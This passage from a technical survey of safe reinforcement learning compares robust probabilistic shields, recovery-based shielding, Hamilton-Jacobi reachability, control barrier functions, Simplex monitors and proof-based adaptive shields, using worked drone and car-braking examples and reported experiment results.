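The shield's guarantee requires the intervals for all the model's probabilities to be right at once. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses the *union bound*: the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances. A grid with 100 cells, four directions and two possible outcomes per move has 800 transitions. For 99 per cent confidence in the whole model, each interval may be wrong with a probability of at most 0.01/800, which raises n from 26,500 to about 59,900.

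High confidence therefore adds few samples. The total is large because each of the 400 combinations of cell and direction needs its own 59,900 samples. That makes 24 million moves, or about nine months of non-stop flying at one move a second. If the designer knows that gusts are equally likely in every cell, there is only one probability to estimate, and 26,500 moves are enough, which takes less than eight hours.

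Repeating the procedure also lowers the overall confidence, because each new set of intervals may miss a true value. A designer who plans ten rounds and wants 99 per cent confidence in all of them has to divide the allowed 1 per cent chance of error by ten as well, which raises n to about 71,400.

### An opponent that weakens as data arrive

The robust MDP brings back the opponent from the two-player game. With no data, every interval runs from 0 to 1, so the opponent can choose any possible outcome. As data accumulate, the intervals shrink towards single values, and the model approaches an ordinary MDP.

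The drone's move east from 3A shows the change. It ends in a crash if no gust occurs in 3A and one then occurs in 4A, a risk of 4.75 per cent with the true gust probability of 0.05. The opponent makes gusts as rare as possible in 3A and as common as possible in 4A. If 5 per cent of the observed moves in each cell had a gust, 99 per cent Hoeffding intervals give these results:

| Moves observed in each cell | Interval for the gust probability | Worst-case risk of flying east |
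|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 100% |
| 100 | 0–21.3% | 21.3% |
| 1,000 | 0–10.1% | 10.1% |
| 10,000 | 3.4–6.6% | 6.4% |
| 100,000 | 4.5–5.5% | 5.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8–5.2% | 4.9% |

A shield with a 5 per cent threshold ought to allow this move, but it blocks the move until each cell has about 426,000 observations. An action whose risk is far below the threshold needs much less data.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use *Clopper–Pearson intervals*, which come from the exact distribution of the counts and are much narrower for rare events. For 50 gusts in 1,000 moves, the interval runs from about 3.4 to 7 per cent instead of 0 to 10.1.

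### What a robust shield guarantees

The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues uses violation budgets but calculates each average with the worst-case probabilities in the intervals. They prove that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows keeps the risk of a violation within the permitted limit, both during and after training.

The guarantee combines a permitted risk, say 1 per cent, with a confidence in the intervals, say 95 per cent. The 1 per cent applies to each run, while the remaining 5 per cent is the chance that the data were misleading, in which case the shield may be too permissive in every run. The probability that a given run fails is therefore at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6 per cent. A safety-critical system should use a confidence much higher than 95 per cent. In the 800-transition grid, raising it to 99.99 per cent takes only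 about 60 per cent more samples by Hoeffding's formula.

The theorem also requires that the safety-relevant model be finite and that some policy meet the limit from the starting state even against the worst probabilities. The designer must also be able to rule out transitions that never appeared in the data, since no number of samples proves that a transition is impossible. The designer can do this if they know in advance which transitions exist, or if they know the smallest probability that any existing transition can have. If this minimum is 5 per cent and the lower ends of the observed outcomes' intervals add up to 97 per cent, at most 3 per cent remains, which is too little for an unseen outcome.

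A second theorem bounds the reward lost to the shield, and the loss shrinks as the intervals narrow. The theorem requires the starting risk to be strictly below the limit. If the shield uses a simplified model, each history in that model must also correspond to only one history of the real system.

A simpler method treats the observed frequencies as exact. If the designer observes 100 moves in 4A, there is about a one-in-four chance that three or fewer will have a gust. In that case, a shield with a 3 per cent threshold allows the drone to fly east from 3A, although the true risk is 4.75 per cent. More data make such errors smaller, but the designer cannot tell from the shield how large they still are.

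Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compare the two methods on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a Pac-Man game, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Learners using shields built from observed frequencies often broke the safety limit when samples were few or moderately many, even though they earned high rewards. The robust shields kept learners within the limit and allowed more reward as the number of samples increased. In one Pac-Man version, the smallest sample sizes gave intervals so wide that no robust shield existed.

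Each evaluation used only 15 episodes and three random seeds. A method with a true violation rate of 6 per cent could still complete all 45 episodes without a violation, so the evidence that the robust shields are safe comes mainly from the theorem. The experiments provide better evidence against the simpler method, which failed often enough for a small test to detect.

### Exploring under a cautious shield

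In these experiments, the samples came from a simulator that could try every action in every state. Brorholt and colleagues instead let a Q-learner collect the samples as it trains. The designer supplies the possible transitions, and the program recomputes the intervals and the shield every 1,000 episodes.

A robust shield blocks actions with too little data as well as actions known to be dangerous, so the learner never collects the data that would show a rarely tried action to be safe. More training doesn't help, because the learner keeps to the few routes it has already measured.

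Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the learner ignore the shield in one step out of 20 and pick any action at random. On two of their five test problems, the learner found better routes this way. But these steps are unprotected, so the method doesn't guarantee safety during training. Its default intervals adapt faster than Hoeffding's but have no stated confidence after finitely many samples.

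The results are mixed. In a task where an agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the final policy crashed in 3.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 99.2 per cent without a shield. It earned 8.3 points, while a learner whose shield used the exact probabilities earned 19.9. In an aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3 per cent of episodes, although the shield's threshold for each action was 5 per cent. The learner had found an imperfect route first and measured it often, so the intervals there were narrow and the route looked safer than better ones it had hardly tried.

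Here, an *optimistic shield* assumes the best probabilities in the intervals instead of the worst. It encourages exploration and blocks an action only once the data show that it is dangerous, so the agent has to try dangerous actions before the shield blocks them. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it later. That order suits a simulator, but on a real machine the risk would be greatest at the start.

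### Requirements that no finite run can settle

Shields protect safety properties. *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, 2018) studies learners that must also meet liveness requirements while maximising their long-run average reward. The requirements are *omega-regular*, which means that a finite automaton can check them on infinite runs. Omega-regular requirements include everything that LTL can express.

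The learner must know beforehand which transitions are possible and a lower bound on their probabilities, but it need not know the rewards or the exact probabilities. This is enough to avoid the impossibility result of Yang and colleagues, whose learner could not tell how long to wait for a rare event. The possible transitions also determine the states from which the controller can still meet the requirement, so a program can remove all other states before learning starts.

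For a pure safety property, an ordinary learner could take over at this point. With a liveness property, the controller must keep balancing reward against the requirement. In one example, action a eventually leads to a state that the controller must visit infinitely often, while action b may give more reward but never leads there. The controller tries both actions often enough to estimate their value. If b is better, it plays b for K steps, then a once, and repeats this cycle forever. A large enough K makes the lost reward as small as desired, and the controller still visits the required state infinitely often with probability 1.

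"With probability 1" still allows exceptional runs in which the visits stop. If the requirement must hold in every run, the controller needs a fallback. In a second example, *a* is certain to satisfy the requirement, while *b* usually yields more reward but satisfies it only by chance. The controller plays *b* for longer and longer periods, and if one of them passes without the required visit, it switches to *a* permanently. By making the periods long enough, the designer can keep the probability of ever switching as low as desired.

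For a system in which the controller can always get from any state to any other, Křetínský and colleagues prove the following, where "best" means the best average reward that any strategy meeting the requirement can approach:

| Requirement | Memory | Reward the learner can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None | Finite | Close to the best, with high probability |
| None | Infinite | The best, with probability 1 |
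| Holds with probability 1 | Finite | Close to the best, with high probability |
| Holds in every run | Infinite | Close to the best, with high probability |

They also prove that stronger combinations are impossible in general. A learner with finite memory can base its decision on only a limited amount of data, so it always has some chance of deciding wrongly. If the requirement must hold in every run, the controller has to give up on b after enough bad luck. That much bad luck has a positive probability, so the controller cannot also earn the best reward with probability 1.

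A third example has two profitable regions separated by a state that the controller may visit only finitely often. The controller must eventually choose a region and stay there, so it can compare the two for only a limited time. Even with infinite memory, any strategy may settle in the worse region for some probabilities and rewards.

These results set limits for every learning algorithm, but the method is far from practical because the number of exploration episodes in the proof grows exponentially with the number of states.

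### Learning how to recover

A shield also needs a safe action to fall back on. In *recovery-based shielding*, a backup policy supplies it. Goodall and Belardinelli's method, RECREG, trains a task policy to maximise reward and, at the same time, a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever violating the safety property. Before each action, the program estimates the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy forever. If the risk is below a limit εₜ for that step, the machine executes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

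The limits for all steps must add up to no more than the total permitted risk ε. This prevents small risks from adding up to more than ε, as they can under an ordinary threshold. The guarantee holds because the remaining risk was below the step's limit when the task policy last acted, and the risk of an earlier violation is at most the sum of the earlier limits. These limits can make control very cautious, since dividing 5 per cent equally over 100 steps leaves 0.05 per cent for each. Goodall and Belardinelli reduce this caution in practice by deducting only each step's immediate risk from the total and carrying the rest forward.

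RECREG has three modes. In the exact mode, the designer supplies the probabilities, and the guarantee holds from the first step. In the model-based mode, the program estimates them from counts. In the model-free mode, it learns the risk of each action directly, with an update similar to Q-learning.

The guarantee is much weaker in the last two modes. The model-based theorem applies only once the learner has tried every action in every state often enough. Errors add up over time, so to estimate a 20-step risk to within 0.01, each step's estimated probabilities must be accurate to within 0.0005. For 100 states, four actions and 99 per cent confidence, the published formula gives about 4 billion visits to each state-action pair, multiplied by an unspecified constant. The model-free mode is guaranteed only to converge eventually. Neither theorem guarantees the machine's safety early in training.

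In tests on small simulated tasks, both learned modes reached the required safety level almost everywhere, with some shortfalls in the larger state spaces. The main results average only the final 100 training episodes, so they are good evidence that the method produces safe policies but don't show whether it collects its first data safely.

### Where the first safe samples come from

There are four common sources, and each leaves something unprotected.

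If the designer knows the possible transitions but not their probabilities, a program can solve the two-player game and give the learner an absolute shield. The learner can then collect data with no risk of a violation, provided the list of transitions is complete. But it collects no data from states outside the winning region. The game rules out cell 4A, for example, so a drone under this shield never measures the gusts there. It can estimate them only if data from safe states also describes dangerous ones, as it would if the same wind blew in 4A and the open cells. Buildings that funnel the wind would make that assumption false.

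A designer can use recorded data to build the first shield before the learner acts. Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with a chosen confidence, their shield allows only actions after which the controller can still keep the risk below the threshold. They also used the same data to improve on the policy that had generated it. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, they ran the experiment 1,000 times with each amount of data. For every amount, the average of the ten worst shielded results was better than the average result without a shield. On a frozen lake, a small data set led to a policy that avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

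The recorded policies in these tests chose random actions at least half the time, which gave the data good coverage. A policy that random would not be safe on a real drone, and data recorded from careful pilots would have far larger gaps. Where the data has gaps, the intervals stay wide and the shield blocks the action.

A simulator can supply as many samples as the formulas require. Sampling is useful even to a designer who owns the simulator, because its program may be too complicated for anyone to read the probabilities from it. But the resulting confidence applies only to the simulator. The intervals measure the error from having too few samples, not the reality gap, so they can become very narrow around a value that is wrong for the real environment.

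The last source is a region in which a simple controller is already known to be safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) assumes such a region and a backup controller that keeps the machine inside it. The learner may leave the region only if the backup could bring the machine back within a fixed number of steps with high probability. This prediction comes from a learned model of the machine's motion, so the guarantee outside the region holds only once the model's error estimates are reliable. Until then, the machine has to stay inside. This is probably the most practical choice for a real machine, since many already have a slow but trusted controller.

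### When the environment changes

The sample sizes above are valid only if the probabilities stay the same. Suppose a drone has recorded 100,000 moves with gusts in 5 per cent of them, and the weather then changes so that gusts occur in 10 per cent of moves. After 10,000 more moves, the overall frequency is only about 5.5 per cent, and the 99 per cent interval runs from 5.0 to 5.9. The interval excludes the true probability of 10 per cent, and the large amount of old data makes the estimate slower to correct.

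Using only the latest 10,000 moves would give an interval from 8.4 to 11.6 per cent, which contains the new value. But the intervals would also have been wider, and the shield more cautious, while nothing was changing. A designer can also keep the old data, compare them with a recent sample, and switch to a fallback if the two intervals no longer overlap. In this example, with intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, it takes about 1,300 moves after the change for the two to separate, and until then the shield uses the wrong interval.

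If the designer can bound in advance how far the probabilities may drift, the robust MDP handles the change directly. In the model of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the opponent may choose different probabilities at every step, so the guarantee also covers probabilities that vary within their intervals. Widening the gust interval to 5–10 per cent would protect the drone in both kinds of weather. The worst-case risk of flying east from 3A would then be 0.95 × 0.10, or 9.5 per cent, so the drone would have to take the detour even on calm days.

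None of this helps with a transition that became possible only after the designer listed the possible transitions, such as one caused by a new building in a cell that used to be free. The adaptive strategies for GR(1) games have the same limitation.

### Verifying agents against learned world models

Some researchers want to extend this approach from small state spaces to open environments. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose combining a *world model*, which describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, with a safety specification and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), Delgrange proposes that agents learn such models themselves and keep checking them.

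In this proposal, an agent that meets something new uses a language model to write a small formal model of it and a specification. A model checker checks the formal model against the specification, and the language model uses any counterexample to revise its work. The agent then acts on the result, collects more experience and repeats the process. For example, a warehouse robot that finds a corridor blocked would rewrite its model and plan a new route without retraining.

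The obvious objection is that nobody can validate a model of an open world. A model checker tests whether the program meets the specification, but not whether the program matches the real warehouse. If the program leaves out forklifts, the robot can hit one even though the proof is correct. The interval methods avoid this problem only because they work with a fixed list of states and visit each one thousands of times, and neither is possible in an open environment.

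Delgrange accepts part of this objection and gives a similar example. A robot trained mostly in the main corridor discovers a shortcut that looks advantageous, and its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data don't include the forklifts there. The proposed remedy is to attach an error estimate to each part of the model and to treat the shortcut as uncertified until there are enough data. Validating the whole model is impossible, but this remedy only requires knowing where the model is reliable. The error estimates must still be validated, and Delgrange notes that current ones are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment.

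The proposal is a research agenda without experiments. Some of its parts already exist, including learned models with a measurable error and theorems on updating neural-network policies without making them worse. Delgrange warns that in the full loop, the generated programs may be inconsistent, verification may be too slow to repeat so often, and small errors in the model or the specification may grow from one revision to the next.

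A version of RECREG for neural networks is closer to a working system. It learns a world model from screen images of the video game *Seaquest* and simulates the backup policy inside that model before allowing an action. One requirement was that the submarine surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Goodall and Belardinelli report few violations and higher rewards than the competing methods. Their safety guarantee carries over only if the learned model is accurate enough, and no sample-size formula like Hoeffding's can yet establish that for a neural network that reads images.

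## Controllers for continuous motion

Most of the games and shields so far had states that could be listed. A car's position and speed are real numbers, so its states cannot be listed, and a controller has to account for everything that happens between decisions. The choice is still between assuming the worst and learning from experience, and a braking problem is enough to compare the methods.

A car travels at speed v towards the end of a stationary queue, D metres ahead. Every half second its controller sets an acceleration u between −8 m/s² (full braking) and 2 m/s². Slopes, wet patches and worn brakes add a disturbance d between −2 and 2 m/s², so the speed changes at the rate u + d. The car must stop before D falls below zero.

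In the worst case, full braking decelerates the car at only 6 m/s². From 30 m/s (108 km/h), it needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop, compared with 56.25 metres without a disturbance.

### Dividing distance and speed into cells

In a grid abstraction of this problem, each state is a cell that groups similar distances and speeds. A program can work out which cells may follow a given cell by simulating the motion from its centre and adding an error bound that covers every other starting point in the cell.

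Suppose each cell measures 1 metre by 1 m/s, so any point is within 0.5 metres and 0.5 m/s of its cell's centre. Over half a second, the speed error adds at most 0.25 metres to the distance error, and the disturbance adds at most another 0.25. The true distance is then within 1 metre of the simulated one, and the true speed within 1.5 m/s. The abstraction needs a transition to every cell that this box touches.

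For other systems, the usual bound grows exponentially with time. If the rates of change at two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states, two runs that start ε apart and face the same disturbance are at most εe^(Lt) apart after time t. Long gaps between decisions therefore make the abstraction much coarser.

The error bound makes the car brake earlier. In the worst case, half a second of full braking takes it from 30 to 27 m/s over 14.25 metres. The model keeps only the cell, so it has to count 15. The same rounding happens in each of the ten half-seconds before the car stops:

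| Length of a cell | Distance the model needs to stop from 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| 5 m | 100 m |
| 1 m | 80 m |
| 0.5 m | 77.5 m |
| 0.1 m | 75.5 m |

Rounding the speed costs nothing here, because the worst-case speed falls by exactly three cells in each period.

The program must also check safety between decisions. When a car approaches a queue, the gap only shrinks, so it is smallest at the end of each half-second period. Behind a moving car, the gap can shrink and grow again within one period. This can happen in the Aalborg cruise-control model, whose proof covered only whole seconds. *SOS* uses a guaranteed version of Euler's method to ensure that the strategy is safe throughout each interval, not only at its ends.

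The cruise-control strategy in *SOS* is a list of almost 6 million configurations, too long for a small on-board computer. A learning program compresses it into a decision tree with 2,713 nodes. A smaller tree, with 1,247 nodes, is still safe but keeps a somewhat larger distance. To make this tree, the program first simplifies the permissive safe strategy, keeping an action in a leaf only if it is safe in every configuration the leaf covers. It then optimises again among the remaining actions.

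### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* starts from the continuous equations of motion. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes safety as a *differential game*, in which the controller and the disturbance both act at every instant. A function l(x) measures how far state x is from failure, and here it is D. The *value function* V(x) is the lowest value l will reach, starting from x, if the controller acts to keep l high and the disturbance acts to lower it. The controller can keep the system safe exactly where V is zero or more.

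For the braking car, the value is the distance left over after a worst-case stop:

V = D − v²/12

At 100 metres and 30 m/s, V is 25. In general, V has to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which for an unlimited horizon is

min { l(x) − V(x), maxᵤ min_d ∇V(x) · f(x, u, d) } = 0

where f gives the rates of change of the state and ∇V contains the slopes of V. The second term is the fastest rate at which the controller can make V grow against the worst disturbance. For the car, this rate is −v − (v/6)(u + d). The best action is u = −8 and the worst disturbance is d = 2, which gives −v + v = 0. The first term is v²/12, which is never negative, so the equation holds.

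Fisac and colleagues let a learner do anything while V is positive and impose the best safe action once V reaches zero. This interferes as little as possible, but it requires a controller that can react instantly. If decisions are half a second apart, the controller must check whether V will still be at least zero at the next one. A car that coasts at 30 m/s could travel 15.25 metres in that half second and speed up to 31 m/s, and then need another 80.1 metres to stop. It can therefore coast only if the queue is at least 95.3 metres away.

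Few systems have a formula for V as short as this one. Usually a program computes V on a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as the drones' game did with the number of drones. At 100 points per dimension, a six-dimensional grid has 10¹² points and takes up about 4 terabytes at four bytes per point. A four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state would need 10⁷² points. Fisac and colleagues point to methods that split a system into loosely connected parts, but these don't apply to every machine.

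### Control barrier functions

A rule that waits until V reaches zero produces sudden, hard braking. A *control barrier function* h limits how quickly the safety margin may shrink. It must be negative in every failure state, and wherever h(x) ≥ 0 there must be an action u such that, for every possible disturbance,

ḣ(x, u, d) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. While h is large, it may fall quickly. At h = 0 it may not fall at all, so the system cannot leave the safe set.

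A safety filter then solves a small optimisation problem for each action u₀ that the learner proposes:

minimise (u − u₀)² subject to the inequality above

Krasowski and colleagues compared this projection with other corrections. For many machines, the inequality is linear in u, and a standard solver finds the answer within a control cycle.

One choice for the car is h = D − v²/12 with α(h) = h. Under the worst disturbance, the inequality becomes u ≤ 6h/v − 8. At 30 m/s, the filter lets the learner coast until the queue is 115 metres away. If the car were still moving at that speed at 100 metres, the filter would brake at 3 m/s², and at 75 metres it would brake at the full 8 m/s². With a steeper α, the filter could brake later and harder.

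That inequality has to hold at every instant. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for controllers that decide at intervals. It requires the worst possible next value to be at least β(V), where β sets how much of the current margin has to remain. If β keeps 80 per cent, a car at 150 metres and 30 m/s, with a margin of 75, must have at least 60 left after half a second. Coasting could leave only 54.7, so the car has to brake at 2 m/s².

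The hard part is finding h. Distance alone doesn't work, because D changes at a rate of −v whatever the brakes do, so close to the queue no action satisfies the inequality. A function that assumes stronger brakes than the car has also fails. With h = D − v²/20, a car at the edge of the supposed safe set would have to brake at 12 m/s², which it cannot do, so the optimisation problem would have no solution.

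Oh and colleagues show the same difficulty on a pendulum that has to stay nearly upright. A barrier function from earlier work is invalid when the motor has limited strength, and one derived by hand is valid but covers only some of the safe states. They prove that the exact value function V is a valid barrier function for the largest possible safe set. This removes the need to guess a barrier function, but it requires computing V.

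### The Simplex arrangement

Engineers often already have a simple controller that is known to be safe. The *Simplex* arrangement, which Lui Sha described in 2001, uses this controller as a backup, as does the run time assurance monitor that Hamilton and colleagues tested. Only the backup and the module that decides when to switch to it need verifying. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* describes monitors, derived from formal proofs, that make this decision for neural networks.

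In the braking problem, the module checks whether full braking, its backup, could still stop the car in time after another half second of the current command. At 30 m/s, it switches to the backup at 95.3 metres if the car is coasting and at 100.8 metres if the car is accelerating at 2 m/s².

The drawback appears when the disturbance is actually zero. Suppose the car coasts at 30 m/s and the queue is 95 metres away. The module switches to the backup, which brakes at the full 8 m/s². Half a second later the car is 81 metres from the queue and moving at 26 m/s, and coasting at that speed needs only 74 metres. The module hands control back, the car coasts for half a second, and the backup takes over again at 68 metres. The car alternates between coasting and full braking, which is safe but unpleasant. A barrier function avoids most of this by braking earlier and more gently.

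The test for switching also takes computing time. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, compare two tests for a quadcopter. An earlier method predicts the next state and evaluates a barrier function with terms up to the fourth power. Their method, Aegis, compares the network's command with that of a verified linear controller and substitutes the linear one if the two differ by more than 0.59. They set this threshold with an optimisation program to avoid unnecessary interventions. Across their test systems, Aegis needed 2.2 times less computing time and 3.9 times less memory, and intervened 1.5 times less often. Neither method let an unsafe command through in these tests.

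### The bound on the front car's braking

In all of these methods, the designer sets the bound on the disturbance, and that bound largely determines how cautious the controller is.

Replace the queue with a car in front, also travelling at 30 m/s. Its driver may brake at any moment, at up to b m/s². The controlled car may coast for half a second before it responds, and then it is sure of braking at only 6 m/s². It needs 95.3 metres to stop, while the front car needs 30²/(2b). The safe following distance is the difference:

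| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Front car's stopping distance | Safe following distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 75 m | 20.3 m | about 4,300 |
| 10 m/s² | 45 m | 50.3 m | about 2,000 |
| It can stop instantly, as in a crash | 0 m | 95.3 m | about 1,100 |

The last column assumes cars 5 metres long. Raising the bound from 6 to 10 more than halves the road's capacity. But if the designer assumes 6 and the front car brakes at 10, the controlled car can hit the front car about 2.4 seconds later at a relative speed of about 49 km/h.

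An assumption of this kind can be easy to overlook. Loos, Witmer and colleagues (2013), in *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers*, prove that two cars never collide if their controller maintains

v_f² ≤ v_l² + 2BD

where v_f is the speed of the following car, v_l that of the leading one and D the gap. The same braking limit B applies to both cars. At equal speeds, the condition therefore holds for any gap at all, which would be wrong if the front car had better brakes. Their controller chooses the largest acceleration that preserves the condition until the next radio message is due.

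A designer can also limit the total effort of a disturbance instead of its strength at each moment, as *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) does. A limit of 2 m/s² lets the disturbance push that hard for the whole five-second stop, although a wet patch may last only one second. If the disturbance can instead add at most 2 m/s of speed in total, the worst case is that it does so immediately, and the car needs 32²/(2 × 8) = 64 metres to stop instead of 75. This bound covers short, strong pushes but not a weak one that never ends, such as the effect of worn brakes. In a simulated crowd, the *LEAP-CBF* filter balanced safety and progress better than filters with a fixed limit, which collided too often when the limit was low and made too little progress when it was high.

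### Measuring the disturbance while driving

A controller can start with a wide bound on the unknown disturbance and tighten it as it collects data. Fisac and colleagues model the disturbance as a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an expected value and a standard deviation at every state. A measurement reduces the uncertainty most at states similar to the one where it was taken, and hardly at all at distant ones.

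Suppose the model starts with an expected disturbance of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 m/s², so a bound of two standard deviations gives the original ±2 m/s². The car then takes ten measurements at one speed, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and they average 0.5 m/s². The expected disturbance rises to 0.49 m/s² and its standard deviation falls to 0.16 m/s², so the upper bound is now 0.8 m/s². Measurements at low speed don't justify a smaller bound at high speed, so the car would need similar data for every speed up to 30 m/s before it could rely on braking at 7.2 m/s² and stop within 62.5 metres instead of 75.

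Data can also show that the bound was too narrow. Fisac and colleagues prove that the safe policy can still keep V from falling below a given level, such as 20 metres, if the bound holds wherever V equals that level, even if it fails elsewhere. When measurements cast doubt on the model, the controller can therefore start to intervene at a higher value of V.

They tested this on a quadrotor that learned to follow a vertical path near the ground without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a point mass. When the researchers switched on a fan that the model did not include, the controller detected the mismatch and kept the quadrotor away from the affected region. Without this check, the quadrotor could hit the ground even under the robust safety policy.

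Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues also used Gaussian processes in a 2017 method that gradually enlarges the set of states from which a controller can bring a system back to its target. The method guarantees stability, but that alone does not keep the system away from obstacles.

The weak point of all these methods is the statistical model. The designer has to decide in advance how smoothly the disturbance varies and how similar two states must be for data from one to be useful in predicting the other. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* that such assumptions are almost impossible to check by experiment. For example, a road that changes from dry to icy within half a metre violates them, and the controller cannot predict the change from data collected on the dry section.

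### Training an opponent

For a machine with dozens of dimensions, reinforcement learning can approximate the game that no grid can hold. ISAACS, a method that Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac published in 2023, trains three neural networks together. Oh and colleagues use a later version:

- The *critic* estimates the smallest future safety margin for a given state, action and disturbance.
- The controller learns actions that raise the critic's estimate.
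- The opponent sees the controller's action and learns disturbances that lower the estimate.

The critic's target comes from the value equation for separate time steps,

V(x) = min { l(x), maxᵤ min_d V(next state) }

which is the continuous counterpart of working backwards from the unsafe states of a finite game. The opponent learns faster than the controller, so that it stays close to the best reply.

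Several parts of the proof no longer hold. The critic only approximates V, so a positive estimate no longer guarantees that a state is safe. If the critic overestimates the braking car's margin by 5 metres, a filter that acts when the estimate reaches zero starts braking at 70 metres instead of 75, and in the worst case the car hits the queue at 28 km/h. The learned opponent may also miss the worst disturbance. *MAGICS* (2024), a successor to ISAACS, proves that its training converges, but only to a local equilibrium. The guarantee for Oh and colleagues' learned constraint covers only opponents similar to the trained one. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) goes further by proving that its iteration converges to the largest robustly safe set, but its experiments still rely on learned disturbances.

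Oh and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated four-legged robot while a trained opponent pushed its body with up to 50 newtons. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 16 per cent without a filter, in 38 per cent with a filter that switched to a backup at the last moment, and in 100 per cent with a filter that used a barrier function. They attribute the switching filter's poor result to errors in the learned value, which make a last-moment switch too late. A barrier function corrects the motion earlier, so it tolerates these errors better. Fifty trials without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6 per cent.

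Designers can recover part of the guarantee afterwards. They can test the finished value function on random samples and shift its threshold until the error rate is acceptable, which gives a statistical guarantee. They can also simulate the backup controller against the opponent before each action, but this check is only as reliable as the simulator.

### Proving a formula for every speed

Nathan Fulton and André Platzer took a different route in 2018. A person writes down the conditions under which each action is safe, called a *control envelope*, and a theorem prover checks them for all real values at once. The logic they used, *differential dynamic logic*, describes programs that alternate between a controller's decision and continuous motion. A typical theorem has the form

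Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

which means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies Init, it stays safe however often the controller acts and the physical system responds. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a train that must stop before position e. The train may always brake. It may accelerate at rate A for the next T seconds only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

where x is its position and B its braking rate. The left side is where the train would stop if it accelerated for the whole period and then braked. The 95.3 metres for the coasting car came from the same formula.

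To prove the theorem, a person finds an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety and remains true after every round of control and motion. For the train, the invariant is that braking now would stop it in time. The proof uses no grid or rounding and has no time limit. Mitsch notes that reachability tools for neural controllers have to overestimate the possible motion, which in practice limits their guarantees to a few seconds. A monitor built from the proved formula only has to evaluate that formula, so it can check a learner at every step with little computation.

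This approach requires expert work. Loos and colleagues needed 334 manual steps for their two-car proof, although a laptop then checked it in 24 seconds. The formula also contains fixed limits such as B, so choosing a cautious value makes the controller permanently cautious.

Feng and colleagues remove this last restriction by leaving the limits as parameters. In one version, the train's true acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the command and θ and φ are unknown. The proof holds for any correct bounds on them, and tighter bounds can only allow more actions. As the train runs, a program computes new bounds from noisy measurements. Each update uses part of a *safety budget* ε, the permitted chance that any bound is ever wrong. If the model is right, every run stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

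Suppose the disturbance on the braking car is constant, and 100 measurements of it average 0.5 m/s², with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5 m/s². If the upper bound computed from them may be wrong with a probability of one in a million, it is 0.74 m/s², and the car needs 62 metres to stop. If the disturbance comes from a slope that changes along the road, the designer has to assume a limit on how quickly it changes, and the bound loosens with every metre the car travels after the measurement.

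The learner may choose which measurements to combine and how much of the budget to use, but it has no access to the measured values. Otherwise it could pick the favourable ones, which would invalidate the statistics.

Feng and colleagues compared their adaptive shield with one that keeps its initial bounds and with no shield:

| Simulated task | Reward without a shield | Reward with adaptive shield | Reward with fixed shield | Crashes in training without a shield |
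|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a crash. The adaptive shield recovered about half of the reward lost to caution in the hill task and nearly all of it in the aircraft task. With the fixed shield, the robot never learned to cross the river. The four tasks required proofs of 32 statements. Of these, 27 needed little or no human help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour. This much work is manageable for a train or an aircraft described by a few variables, but nobody has written such an envelope for a walking robot.

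### Filters on real robots

Recent hardware tests have mostly used learned filters, because the robots are too complex for the exact methods. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged robot play a touchdown game against a person. The attacker has to reach a line before time runs out, and the defender has to stop them. The robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

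Their method, S2C, first trains a filter against a learned opponent and then trains the playing policy with the filter switched on. They prove that a perfect filter costs nothing against opponents who also play safely, since neither side could gain by changing to another safe policy. They compared S2C with four methods that learn safety and the task together, and played ten rounds in each role:

| Method | Attacking: reached the line | Attacking: violations | Defending: held out | Defending: violations |
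|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 7 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| End the training episode at a violation | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Penalty for violations | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
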